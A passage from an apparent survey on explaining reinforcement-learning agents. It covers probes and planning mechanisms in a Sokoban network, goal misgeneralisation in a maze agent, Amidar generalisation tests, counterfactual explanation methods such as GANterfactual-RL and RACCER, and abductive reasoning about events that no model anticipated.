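| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicts the next box correctly fairly often, but changing the activations it uses has almost no effect. Its predictions therefore support the explanation that the agent moves a box because it has chosen it as the next one, but there is little causal evidence for this explanation.

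The agent's planned walking direction matters only when it isn't pushing a box. In the handmade levels it only had to walk to the boxes, whereas on difficult levels it spends much of its time pushing. This may explain why the figures for its direction are low even though the success rates in the handmade levels were over 90%.

The box probe also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. A clip of the agent would not show the reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They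 conclude that most circles give the network time to compute, while a small fraction are probably accidental.

### How the network builds a path

A probe shows what the plan is but not how the network produces it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan directly, and called them path channels. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover ten to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

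To check these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't account for the difference. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with at best 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that merely accompany the plan.

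The network builds a path with kernels, small grids of weights through which each square's new activation depends on its neighbours. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Those that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn, so a path turns mainly where it can't go straight on.
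3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path. The same kernels carry these negative values back along a dead end and erase it, so another path can grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested some of these steps separately. To test how the network erases dead ends, they made the negative activations positive when part of a plan was about to fade. The plan then survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes. In a level with two equally good paths, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both paths active.

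In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose between them. The later study shows that the network does something close to this kind of planning. Paths compete, and the network selects the one with the strongest activation, which is not necessarily the one with the highest expected reward.

Someone who watches the agent would say that it prefers short paths, and this is usually correct because a short path connects box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues loaded the network's memory with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares instead, the agent took the shorter one. Although the starting state was artificial, the result distinguishes a preference for short paths from a preference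 for paths that connect sooner, which lead to the same choices on ordinary levels.

It is harder to say how much of the agent's behaviour the account covers. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain when the agent interrupts its work on one box to move another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no useful reason. The intervention scores apply to individual steps and mechanisms, so they don't measure the fidelity of the whole account. Measuring that would require running the described algorithm on its own and counting how many of the agent's moves it predicts.

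### What breaks on larger boards

The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls. Its kernels work on boards of any size, but its final layers accept only this size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a probe that reads the next action from the last memory layer. On medium-difficulty levels of the original size, the probe chose the same action as the original layers 77.9% of the time, so some failures on larger boards may be due to the probe.

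With this change, the agent solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) that were no larger than its training boards and 64 of 484 levels (13%) that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. These levels came from collections made for human players and can differ from the training levels in more than size, so the drop does not measure the effect of size alone.

A simpler test kept the same layout but varied its size. The agent had to move boxes through a zigzag of corridors, a long but uncomplicated task. It solved every version up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, no matter how much extra time it had.

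Large boards cause trouble because activations in the path channels fade as a path grows. On a 40 × 40 board, this kept the plan from extending beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each extension keeps 90% of the previous square's activation. After ten squares, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% is left, which may be enough to complete the path, but after 30 squares only about 4% is left.

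Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. In the illustration, this raises the factor per square from 0.9 to 1.08, so the activation no longer fades. In the real network, other functions keep it from growing without limit. The modified agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of a level with a dead end, which the original agent had solved only at 20 × 20. On still larger boards, the paths faded again. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on the 40 × 40 level, while other activations changed chaotically. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that works, but its detailed results support 1.2.

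The mechanism therefore carries over to larger boards, but a verbal description of it doesn't predict when the agent will fail. "It extends paths from boxes and targets until they meet" would suggest that a 16 × 16 zigzag is no harder in principle than a 15 × 15 one, because it leaves out how much activation the path loses per square. This detail hardly matters on the training boards, so nobody testing the explanation there would notice that it was missing.

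The researchers also knew about the failures before they found this cause, so they explained the limit only after seeing it. The repair is better evidence, because they derived it from the mechanism and it changed the outcome. But they chose the best of several ways of scaling the weights, and the reported successes come from two kinds of level.

### An agent with two possible goals

In an earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network inside an agent that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The agent's behaviour in training is consistent with both seeking cheese and going to the top right.

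The researchers first looked for patterns in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps. An ideal agent would consider only the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls.

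Mini and colleagues examined activations about halfway through the network and found 11 of 128 channels that were active at the cheese's position. They then replaced these activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the decision mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

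Changing just one of the 32,768 activations in this part of the network often made the agent walk towards the corresponding place in the maze. This worked less reliably in larger mazes and for places far from the usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than changing all 11 channels, so the network must also process the cheese's position in ways the researchers had not found.

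These results show how information about the cheese reaches the decision, but not how the network weighs the cheese against the corner. Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to seek cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. This is more consistent with a signal for where the cheese is than with one for how strongly the agent seeks it. The interventions therefore don't justify calling these channels the agent's "goal".

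### Small networks and selected behaviour

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, argues that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A similar objection applies to the Sokoban and maze agents. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights and the maze network 3.5 million, both very small by current standards. Researchers chose them partly because their tasks are easy to see on a board.

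Taufeeque and colleagues addressed the concern about handmade levels by using 24,000 test cases from difficult standard levels. In 2025 they also examined four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. All four had path channels and kernels that extend paths, and most showed the suppression between directions. Their automatic method for finding the channels was imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels of the network they had labelled by hand.

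Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that explanations based on weights apply to every input, whereas many explanations of language models hold only for the prompt on which researchers tested them. This is an advantage, since the same kernels operate on every board, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions for every board, as the zigzag levels show.

Evidence from other designs is more limited. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network without memory and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues could read future box movements from the network without memory with an F1 score of 84.5%. This suggests a similar plan, but the network may build it differently.

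*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* cites an argument by Orgad and colleagues that few findings about mechanisms have led to concrete improvements in performance. The repaired Sokoban agent is a small counterexample, because knowing how paths fade let the researchers solve levels that the original network could not.

A harder problem for an engineer with a delivery robot is that a robot that steers by camera may have no internal map of its surroundings. All these game-playing networks keep a map that lines up with the board, so researchers could check what the network had stored for each square. The robot's route may instead depend on activations that don't correspond to any particular place. The engineer could still train a probe for "will turn left at the next junction" and test it by intervention, but would first have to guess which concepts the network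 uses.

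## Whether an explanation holds in unfamiliar situations

On the 16 × 16 zigzag level, the Sokoban agent and the verbal account of how it extends paths both failed. The two don't have to fail together. Suppose an explanation of the delivery robot states that it drives through clear doorways and stops at occupied ones. One day a crowd fills a doorway, and any of these four things could happen:

| | The explanation predicts the action | The explanation doesn't predict it |
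|---|---|---|
| The robot acts well | It stops, and the crowd moves on after a minute | It turns around and takes another free route |
| The robot acts badly | It waits through a two-hour party, although another route is free | It drives into the crowd |

An explanation that correctly predicts a bad action is useful. If it predicts that a delivery robot will wait for two hours, for example, an engineer can add a time limit. If the robot instead takes a route that the explanation didn't predict, and the parcel still arrives on time, nobody may notice that the explanation was wrong. An engineer therefore has to compare predicted actions with actual ones to learn whether an explanation still holds, and measure reward separately to learn whether the robot still does its job.

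### When visit frequencies change

A fidelity score is an average over recorded time steps, so it can change even if the policy and the explanation stay the same. Let d(s) be the old share of time steps that the robot spends in state *s*, d′(s) the new share, and m(s) equal to 1 if the explanation predicts the right action there and 0 otherwise. Then

F′ − F = Σ (d′(s) − d(s)) · m(s).

The score falls furthest if the explanation is wrong in every state that becomes more frequent and right in every state that becomes rarer. This gives a limit on the change in either direction:

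|F′ − F| ≤ ½ Σ |d′(s) − d(s)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the old and new frequencies. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no states in common.

For example, the explanation that predicts "drive on" everywhere near the doorway had a fidelity of 0.8 there. If people stand in the doorway in 50% of the time steps instead of 20%, its fidelity falls to 0.5. The distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so this is the largest drop this distance allows. Over whole trips, fidelity falls only from 0.99 to 0.975 if the robot still spends 5% of its time near doorways.

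For states in the recordings, the engineer can keep a list of where the explanation was right and recalculate the average with the new frequencies, so she doesn't need to rely on the limit. But the old score contains no information about states that never occurred, because they had zero weight in it. Suppose the robot starts to spend 30% of its time in a new wing and otherwise behaves as before. An explanation that scored 0.99 before could now score anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on how accurate it is there.

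More recordings of the same kind help only slowly. If 300 independent trips pass without a crowd, crowds could still occur on up to 1% of trips, at 95% confidence, and this bound holds only while conditions in the building stay the same. To learn more, someone has to put the agent into situations it doesn't get into by itself.

### Changing a game that the agent has mastered

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states can be reached from a starting state, but the agent's policy doesn't lead to them. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions leads to, although the environment's rules still determine what would happen in them.

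Witty and colleagues illustrate unreachable states with a grid world in which every move takes the agent one column to the right. The agent can never get to the upper left corner, but it could still reach the goal if someone placed it there. An agent that stores its values in a table could visit every off-policy state during training and do well in all of them without generalising, so they regard unreachable states as the real test of generalisation.

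Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, trained an agent on a 25 × 16 grid with a wall in the middle. The agent learned the best path from its starting point, so an ordinary performance test would have found nothing wrong. Lee then compared it with the optimal policy in two off-policy states. The optimal policy reached the goal from only one of them, a difference that could have helped explain the effect of the wall, but the trained agent failed from both.

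The larger experiment used the game Amidar, in which the player earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment of the board and has to avoid five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a version whose board they could edit, and trained a deep Q-network on the normal game for about 50 million actions. They created off-policy states by letting the agent take over from human players or other trained agents, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game. They created unreachable states by making one of five changes to the board before the game began.

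They also trained a separate agent on each changed game, to find out how much reward was available there:

| Change to the board | Reward of an agent trained with the change, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

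The original agent did worst when some segments were already filled in or the player started somewhere else. It mostly stood still, and often lost without crossing any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left less of the level to complete. Agents trained on these two kinds of changed game earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward, so the games were not too hard. The agent trained with enemies removed earned 14%, which is difficult to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the low figure suggests that something went wrong in training that agent.

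Witty and colleagues also subtracted the reward the agent collected from the value its network had predicted. In normal games, the errors were small and spread about evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the reward, and its errors were largest where the agent earned least. An explanation based on these values would therefore suggest that the agent would do well just when it was about to get stuck. The robot at the top of the staircase, which HIGHLIGHTS left out of its summary, had the same problem.

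Amidar always starts in the same way and contains no randomness, so an agent can do well by memorising moves. An agent trained with more variety, by starting each training game with 50 random actions, scored almost twice as much as the original agent both when it took over from human players and in all the changed games. The study shows that a high score in normal play can hide such failures, but not how common they are, because it covers only one game and one type of network.

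### Can a network that generalises badly support counterfactual explanations?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if the state or the action had been different. Lee infers from the Amidar results that the network cannot support this kind of reasoning because it fails to generalise, and that explanations based only on an agent's value and policy networks are unlikely to work.

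A network's failure to generalise doesn't rule out counterfactual explanations of its behaviour, at least when the question is about the policy. One such question is "What would the agent do if this segment were already filled in?" Anyone with the network and an editable game can answer it by making the change. The answer, "it would stand still", is true even though standing still is a bad idea, and it may be the most useful thing an engineer learns about the agent.

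Lee's conclusion does hold for the question of how much reward the agent would have earned, because the network's own estimate would be far too high in the changed game. But if a simulator is available, the engineer can answer the question by running the agent from the changed state and adding up the reward.

Lee's inference is also reasonable for general explanations. Someone who watches normal games might conclude that the agent heads for unfilled segments and avoids enemies. If filling in one segment makes the agent stop moving, that explanation is wrong, and a correct one may need too many exceptions to be usable. Even an agent that generalises well may not have a short explanation, since a network can act well on every board for reasons that are hard to describe.

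Lee's own solution compares two policies. The agent follows its learned policy until it reaches a certain state, then either continues or switches to a baseline policy. The method splits the expected reward into the part before this state and the part after it, and selects the state where switching makes the largest difference. It calculates both outcomes from the environment's rules, so the network's inflated estimates do not distort them. However, Lee demonstrates it only on small problems such as a grid world and blackjack, where those rules are known.

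### Generating altered frames

Editing a game by hand requires someone to guess which change matters. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, train a network to find such a change. They group recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. A second network learns to recognise artificial frames and to predict the agent's action, which pushes the generator towards realistic frames that fit the target action. The generator must also be able to restore the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes.

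In one example, a Pac-Man agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. In an altered frame without the ghost, it does, so it was probably avoiding the ghost.

A generated frame is only a true counterfactual if the agent chooses the requested action when it sees the frame. Three Pac-Man agents did so for 46% to 59% of the frames, and two Space Invaders agents did so for 53% and 70%. With an older method, the figures were between 17% and 28%. An engineer can check each frame and discard the failures, but the check is imperfect because the agent normally sees four consecutive frames, which show how things move. The generator produces only one, which the researchers copied four times, so the agent was tested on a screen where nothing moved, which is itself unusual for it.

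The user study used three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one was rewarded most for eating blue ghosts, one only for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five important states for each agent and had to pick the object that mattered most to it. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method's frames, and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The difference between the group without counterfactuals (30 people) and the GANterfactual-RL group (23 people) was significant.

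Counterfactuals did not make people better at choosing which agent should play for them if they wanted to score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowing which strategy suits the game. Counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either, and some complained about visual errors in the frames. At most 28% of the older method's Pac-Man frames changed the action as intended, yet people who saw them still scored higher, with 1.18 points, than people who saw none. A better score in such a study therefore doesn't show that the explanations were accurate.

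### Searching among reachable states

A generated frame may show a situation that could never arise. *RACCER* (2023), by Jasmina Gajcin and Ivana Dusparic, avoids this by searching only through states that the agent can reach. If someone asks why the delivery robot waits instead of turning, the method tries sequences of actions in a simulator until it finds a state in which the robot would turn. It prefers states that are few actions away, that those actions are likely to lead to despite any randomness, and that lie on a path the agent's policy is likely to take. RACCER calls this last property fidelity, which here does not mean the share of matched actions.

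RACCER has three versions. The original builds a tree of possible futures, while the other two use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sequences of actions. RACCER-Advance searches for a future in which the agent would decide differently. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and searches for what would have had to happen differently for the agent to make another choice now.

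Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand agents better than those of a baseline method, GANterfactual-RL. The user study had 153 participants in two groups, each of which saw counterfactuals from one method. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states and then answered questions about the agent's behaviour.

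Gajcin also developed semifactual explanations, which describe a very different situation with the same outcome, such as "even if the person were three metres away, the robot would still stop". They seem well suited to showing how far a rule extends. People rated them highly, but Gajcin found no significant effect on their understanding of the agent.

RACCER favors states that are only a few likely steps away, which makes its examples believable but limits what they can show about unfamiliar situations. The agent probably visits such states anyway. The search would hardly ever find a crowd in the doorway if crowds were rare in the simulator, and it could not produce Amidar's prefilled boards at all.

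### Starting the agent somewhere else

Clips of normal behaviour have the same limitation, which Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) try to overcome in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They run the agent, interrupt it at a random moment, and let a different policy steer it to an unusual state. The agent then takes over again, and people watch what it does. Because the agent reaches the unusual state through ordinary actions, the clips never begin in an impossible one.

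Frost and colleagues explain which changes between training and use such clips could prepare people for. Applied to the delivery robot, their reasoning goes like this:

| What changes | Would the clips help? |
|---|---|
| The robot starts its trips in another part of the building | Yes, if the exploring policy went there |
| It starts in a wing that it could not enter before | Probably not |
| Someone removes a wall, but the robot's network responds as before | Yes |
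| New floors make it slide everywhere | Probably not |
| One slippery spot pushes it into an unusual position | Yes, for what it does afterwards |

To test the method, they trained an agent in a small world of four connected rooms. It always started in one room, and it usually failed when it started elsewhere. People watched ten clips and then had to identify, from three videos, how the agent would behave from a different starting room:

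| Clips | Correct video (chance: 33.3%) | Correct prediction of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments of normal runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Moments when the agent was most certain | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Unusual starting points | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The scores of 4.0% and 14.6% are far below chance, so the clips of normal behaviour misled people. The clips accurately showed a capable agent, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one place probably does well everywhere.

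Clips from unusual starting points removed this error but added little understanding, since 36.4% is barely better than guessing. Each group also had only ten people. The groups did not differ significantly in predicting success or failure. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "failure" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

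The researchers also programmed the exploring policy by hand to reach every part of the small world equally often, which is impossible in most realistic environments. A learned exploring policy would miss some places, so the clips would not show how the agent behaves there.

### Counterfactuals with many possible actions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that combines GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER so that engineers can use them with different agents. The test case is a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system, in which an agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Each state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. An action specifies which station to take bikes from, which station to send them to,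 and how many to move, which gives about 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 possible actions.

All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of 100 important states, but they differed in other respects:

| Method | Time per explanation | Share of features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
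| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast because it trains for more than half a day beforehand. The implausible states it generated broke simple rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. RACCER takes its states from the simulator, where these rules can't be broken.

The tree search is slow because there are so many actions. It tries every action in each state it expands, and Gajcin and colleagues allowed 300 expansions. That would be enough for the initial state and the 250 states one action away, leaving 49 for the up to 62,500 states two actions away. The heuristic can direct the search towards promising states, but the search will never expand most of the states at that distance. Gajcin also concludes that these methods struggle in environments with large action spaces.

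To make the task manageable, the researchers counted any change in the agent's action as a counterfactual, even moving nine bikes instead of ten, a difference few people would ask about. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26, so a user can't tell which of them led to the different decision. An engineer could find out by changing the features back one at a time, but the states in between may again be implausible. Nobody has yet tested whether the bike-sharing explanations help users, which Gajcin and colleagues name as a limitation.

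### Flagging doubtful competence

Pedro Sequeira and colleagues developed interestingness analysis, which uses numbers from the agent's own experience to flag moments that deserve attention. This can help people decide which of the many possible situations to examine first. Lee notes that they distinguish analysis of the environment, analysis of the agent's interaction with it, and a meta-analysis that builds on both.

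One useful number is the agent's confidence in its choice. If *n* actions are available and the policy takes action *i* with probability pᵢ, it can be defined as

C = 1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n.

C is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and 0 if all actions are equally likely. Suppose the robot can drive on, stop or turn. In an empty corridor, its probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so C is about 0.90. In front of a crowd, they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so C is about 0.02. An engineer should therefore test the robot with crowds. She should also distrust any explanation that predicts a single action there, because that prediction would be right at most 40% of the time.

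Low confidence doesn't always mean low competence, since a robot may have no preference between two equally good routes. Another measure that can help separate these cases is how rarely the agent has met similar states. The Amidar study by Witty and colleagues supports this idea. They compared activations in the network's last layer and found that the states the agent handled worst were also furthest from those it had seen in training.

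Another measure is the difference between the predicted value of a state and the reward plus discounted value one step later, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount factor. If the robot expects 7 points at the doorway, then loses 0.1 and ends up in a state it values at −3, the difference is about −10 when γ is 1, which shows that something unexpected happened. But this measure can miss an agent that is stuck. Suppose an agent stands still, earns nothing and keeps expecting 10 points, with γ at 0.99. The difference at each step is only 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, although the prediction is wrong by 10 points. Comparing predicted values with the reward from complete runs, as Witty and colleagues did, would expose the error.

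A flag of this kind is therefore a reason to test a state, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that no problem exists, because a network can be confidently wrong, particularly in states unlike those it trained on. The analysis also covers only states that someone has recorded or constructed, so it works best alongside modified games and unusual starting points.

### When fewer abstract states help with larger tasks

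Some agents fail in larger versions of a task because they distinguish too many situations. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the children's game of hot and cold. An agent looks for a goal on an endless grid. It can't see its position and learns only whether its last move took it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). In training it starts at most three steps from the goal, and in one test it starts 50 steps away.

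The agent's abstract state consists of its last few moves and the signals that followed. Each additional step in this memory multiplies the number of possible abstract states by up to eight, because there are four moves and two signals. Mustakim and Lehnert listed all the memories that could occur in training and counted how often each move was the best one, rather than training a network. The agent moved at random when its memory wasn't on the list.

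The agent performed best with a memory of four steps. With only one or two, it often lacked the information to choose well. Longer memories also hurt performance, because far from the goal the agent kept encountering sequences that had never occurred in training. A long memory almost identifies a particular place on the grid, while a short one captures only the direction to move in, which matters equally at any distance.

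They also prove a limit on how much reward such an agent loses in the new task. One part of the loss comes from merging situations that should stay apart, and it shrinks as the number of abstract states grows. Another comes from abstract states that the agent didn't encounter in training, and it grows. Under their assumptions, this part depends on the fraction

(N − 1) / (T + N − 1),

where N is the number of abstract states and T the number of training steps. With 1,000 steps, the fraction is about 0.9% for 10 abstract states and 50% for 1,000. Small abstract state spaces help only if the larger task follows the same rules and the agent has met the relevant abstract states. In another example, a sign at the start of a corridor points towards the goal. An agent that remembers only the sign can handle a corridor of any length, but not if every sign in its training pointed the same way.

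The result is about agents that choose their actions using the abstract states, so it doesn't show that an explanation with few abstract states is more likely to hold in unfamiliar situations. Describing an ordinary deep network with three abstract states doesn't change how the network works. Suppose a robot has trained in short corridors with signs, and the explanation is "it follows the sign". The network may have learned to do that, or it may have memorised the whole sequence of observations that comes after each sign. Both possibilities fit the robot's behaviour in the short corridors perfectly. In a corridor five times as long, the explanation still predicts that the robot follows the sign, but a robot that memorised sequences may wander at random.

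Even if the agent does use the same few abstract states, they may not be enough to answer every question about it. Mustakim and Lehnert give the example of an agent that walks left along a chain of positions to a goal. A model with two abstract states, "not there yet" and "there", is enough to choose every move. But averaging distorts the timing, as it did with the waits at the doorway. If the agent always starts ten steps away, the model gives it a 10% chance of arriving at each step, although it always arrives at the tenth. "It walks left until it reaches the goal" therefore correctly explains the agent's behavior from any distance, but a technician couldn't use the same two states to predict when it will arrive.

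## Explaining events that no model anticipated

To use a what-if tool, someone has to describe the altered situation in the terms of the agent's model. Nobody can do this for the delivery robot's closed glass door, because the robot's state is the same as in front of a free doorway. An engineer who wants to explain the crash has to add something to the model, and first she has to find out that something is missing. The work goes roughly like this:

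1. **Notice the contradiction.** The model predicted that the robot would be in the next corridor two seconds later. It is still at the doorway, and it has lost 50 points.
2. **Decide what is responsible.** There may be something new in the doorway, a distance sensor may be broken, or the network may have chosen an unusual action. The recordings rule out the last possibility, because the robot always drives on in this state.
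3. **Propose a cause.** Perhaps the doorway contains a barrier that the sensors can't detect.
4. **Check it.** The engineer holds a sheet of cardboard against the glass. If the sensors register the cardboard, they work. She then opens the door and sends the robot through again.
5. **Revise the model.** She adds a variable for transparent barriers, a way to measure it, and a rule that driving on fails when a barrier is present.

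What to blame here is partly the engineer's choice. A distance sensor that works as designed still misses glass, so she can blame either the glass door or the sensor. Her choice determines whether she puts a sticker on the glass or buys a different sensor.

### What the usual explanations would show

A saliency map of the moment before the crash would highlight the distance readings, because the robot drove on in response to them. The map would be accurate, but it doesn't predict what happens next, so the crash can't show that it was wrong.

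A policy map does contain such a prediction. Suppose it covers 2,000 passages through free doorways, all of which ended in the next corridor. The owner then keeps the glass door closed half the time, and 50 of the next 100 arrivals end in a crash. A map that pools all the recordings puts the probability of a crash at 50/2,100, or about 2.4%, although the true figure at this door is now 50%. Someone reading the map would probably attribute the crashes to bad luck.

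In a causal graph, "drive on" leads to "in the next corridor", which leads to "parcel delivered", so the engineer can see which link failed. But if the graph's only cause of collisions is a person in the way, she gets either that explanation, which the detector's reading contradicts, or no explanation.

### A gap that researchers named in 2021

In Dazeley and colleagues' framework for explaining agents, an outcome results either from an action the agent chose or from an event outside its control, such as a slipping wheel or another actor's interference. To explain an event, the agent has to predict which state would have followed without it. It can then compare what it would have done in that expected state with what it did in the actual one. Identifying the event is a further step.

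Agents that learn only values do not predict the next state, because a Q-value does not specify it. Dazeley and colleagues add that methods for making agents robust in changing environments rarely predict future states either, so an agent would need a separate predictive model. They found no reinforcement learning work that explained events in changing environments, and pointed to older work in planning as a precedent.

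Five years later, Baier and colleagues still list the problem as open. They distinguish unmodelled side effects of the agent's own actions from environmental changes that the agent didn't cause. They also ask how to explain why an agent changes its plan after such an event. Work from before and after 2021 covers parts of the problem, but most of it concerns planning systems or adaptation rather than explaining deep networks.

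### Noticing a surprise and assigning blame

*A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018) describes *surprise-based learning*, in which an agent compares each prediction with the next observation and adjusts its model of the world when the two differ noticeably. This requires a threshold for what counts as noticeable. If a robot makes 10,000 predictions a day and ordinary noise spoils one in 1,000, an engineer who investigates every mismatch has ten false alarms a day. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but may also miss events the model didn't anticipate, such as an encounter with a glass door.

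An agent can also receive the contradictory observation and carry on as before. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tested agents built on language models in situations where the environment didn't respond as expected, for example because a web page loaded late. Many of the agents tended to overlook the anomaly, though newer models may do better.

A text game in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell why an action failed. The agent has to use tools to remove obstacles, such as a key to open a locked chest. Normally, the usual tool works 80% of the time and the alternative does nothing. In a changed world, the usual tool never works and the alternative works instead. Every failure produces the same observation, "nothing", so a single failure could be due to bad luck or a changed rule.

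Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to the rule having changed, and attempts are independent. Each attempt is certain to fail if the rule has changed and has a 20% chance of failing otherwise, so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five. The probability of a change rises to about 5% after one failure, 20% after two and 56% after three. Trying the alternative tool can be more informative than many repeated failures, because it works only if the rule has changed and so settles the question in one attempt.

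This calculation works because the agent knows both possibilities and how likely a failure is under each. For the glass door, the robot might compare "the wheels slipped" with "something else happened", but it can't calculate how likely a crash is under "something else happened".

### Abduction and its list of possible causes

Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) gives a formal definition that goes back to Levesque in 1989. A hypothesis α explains an observation *q*, given a knowledge base KB, if

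KB ∪ {α} is consistent, and KB ∪ {α} ⊨ q.

In words, the hypothesis must not contradict what the system already accepts, and together with that knowledge it must imply the observation.

Suppose the robot's knowledge base contains two rules: driving on succeeds unless the doorway is occupied or the wheels slip, and a doorway with clear distance readings is unoccupied. The readings are clear, but the robot doesn't get through. An occupied doorway would imply this failure, but it contradicts the readings. Wheel slip would also imply the failure and is consistent with the readings, so abduction returns it as the explanation, although it is false. If slipping weren't listed as a possible cause, abduction would return no explanation.

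*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes the same dependence for events. Event abduction infers what happened between two moments from the beliefs at each moment and a description of the possible events, so it can't infer an event missing from that description.

In *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, 2024), explanations consist only of "surprises", which are facts that changed between true and false at some point. The method looks for minimal sets of surprises that account for observations with known times, and gives the interval in which each surprise must have occurred.

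For example, the robot gets through the doorway at 9:00, fails at 10:00 and gets through again at 11:00. Two surprises are enough to explain this, one that made the doorway impassable between 9:00 and 10:00 and one that made it passable again between 10:00 and 11:00. This explanation gives the engineer two periods to look up in the building's records, although it doesn't mention glass. It also counts against a permanent fault in the robot.

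### Learning a new event from failed explanations

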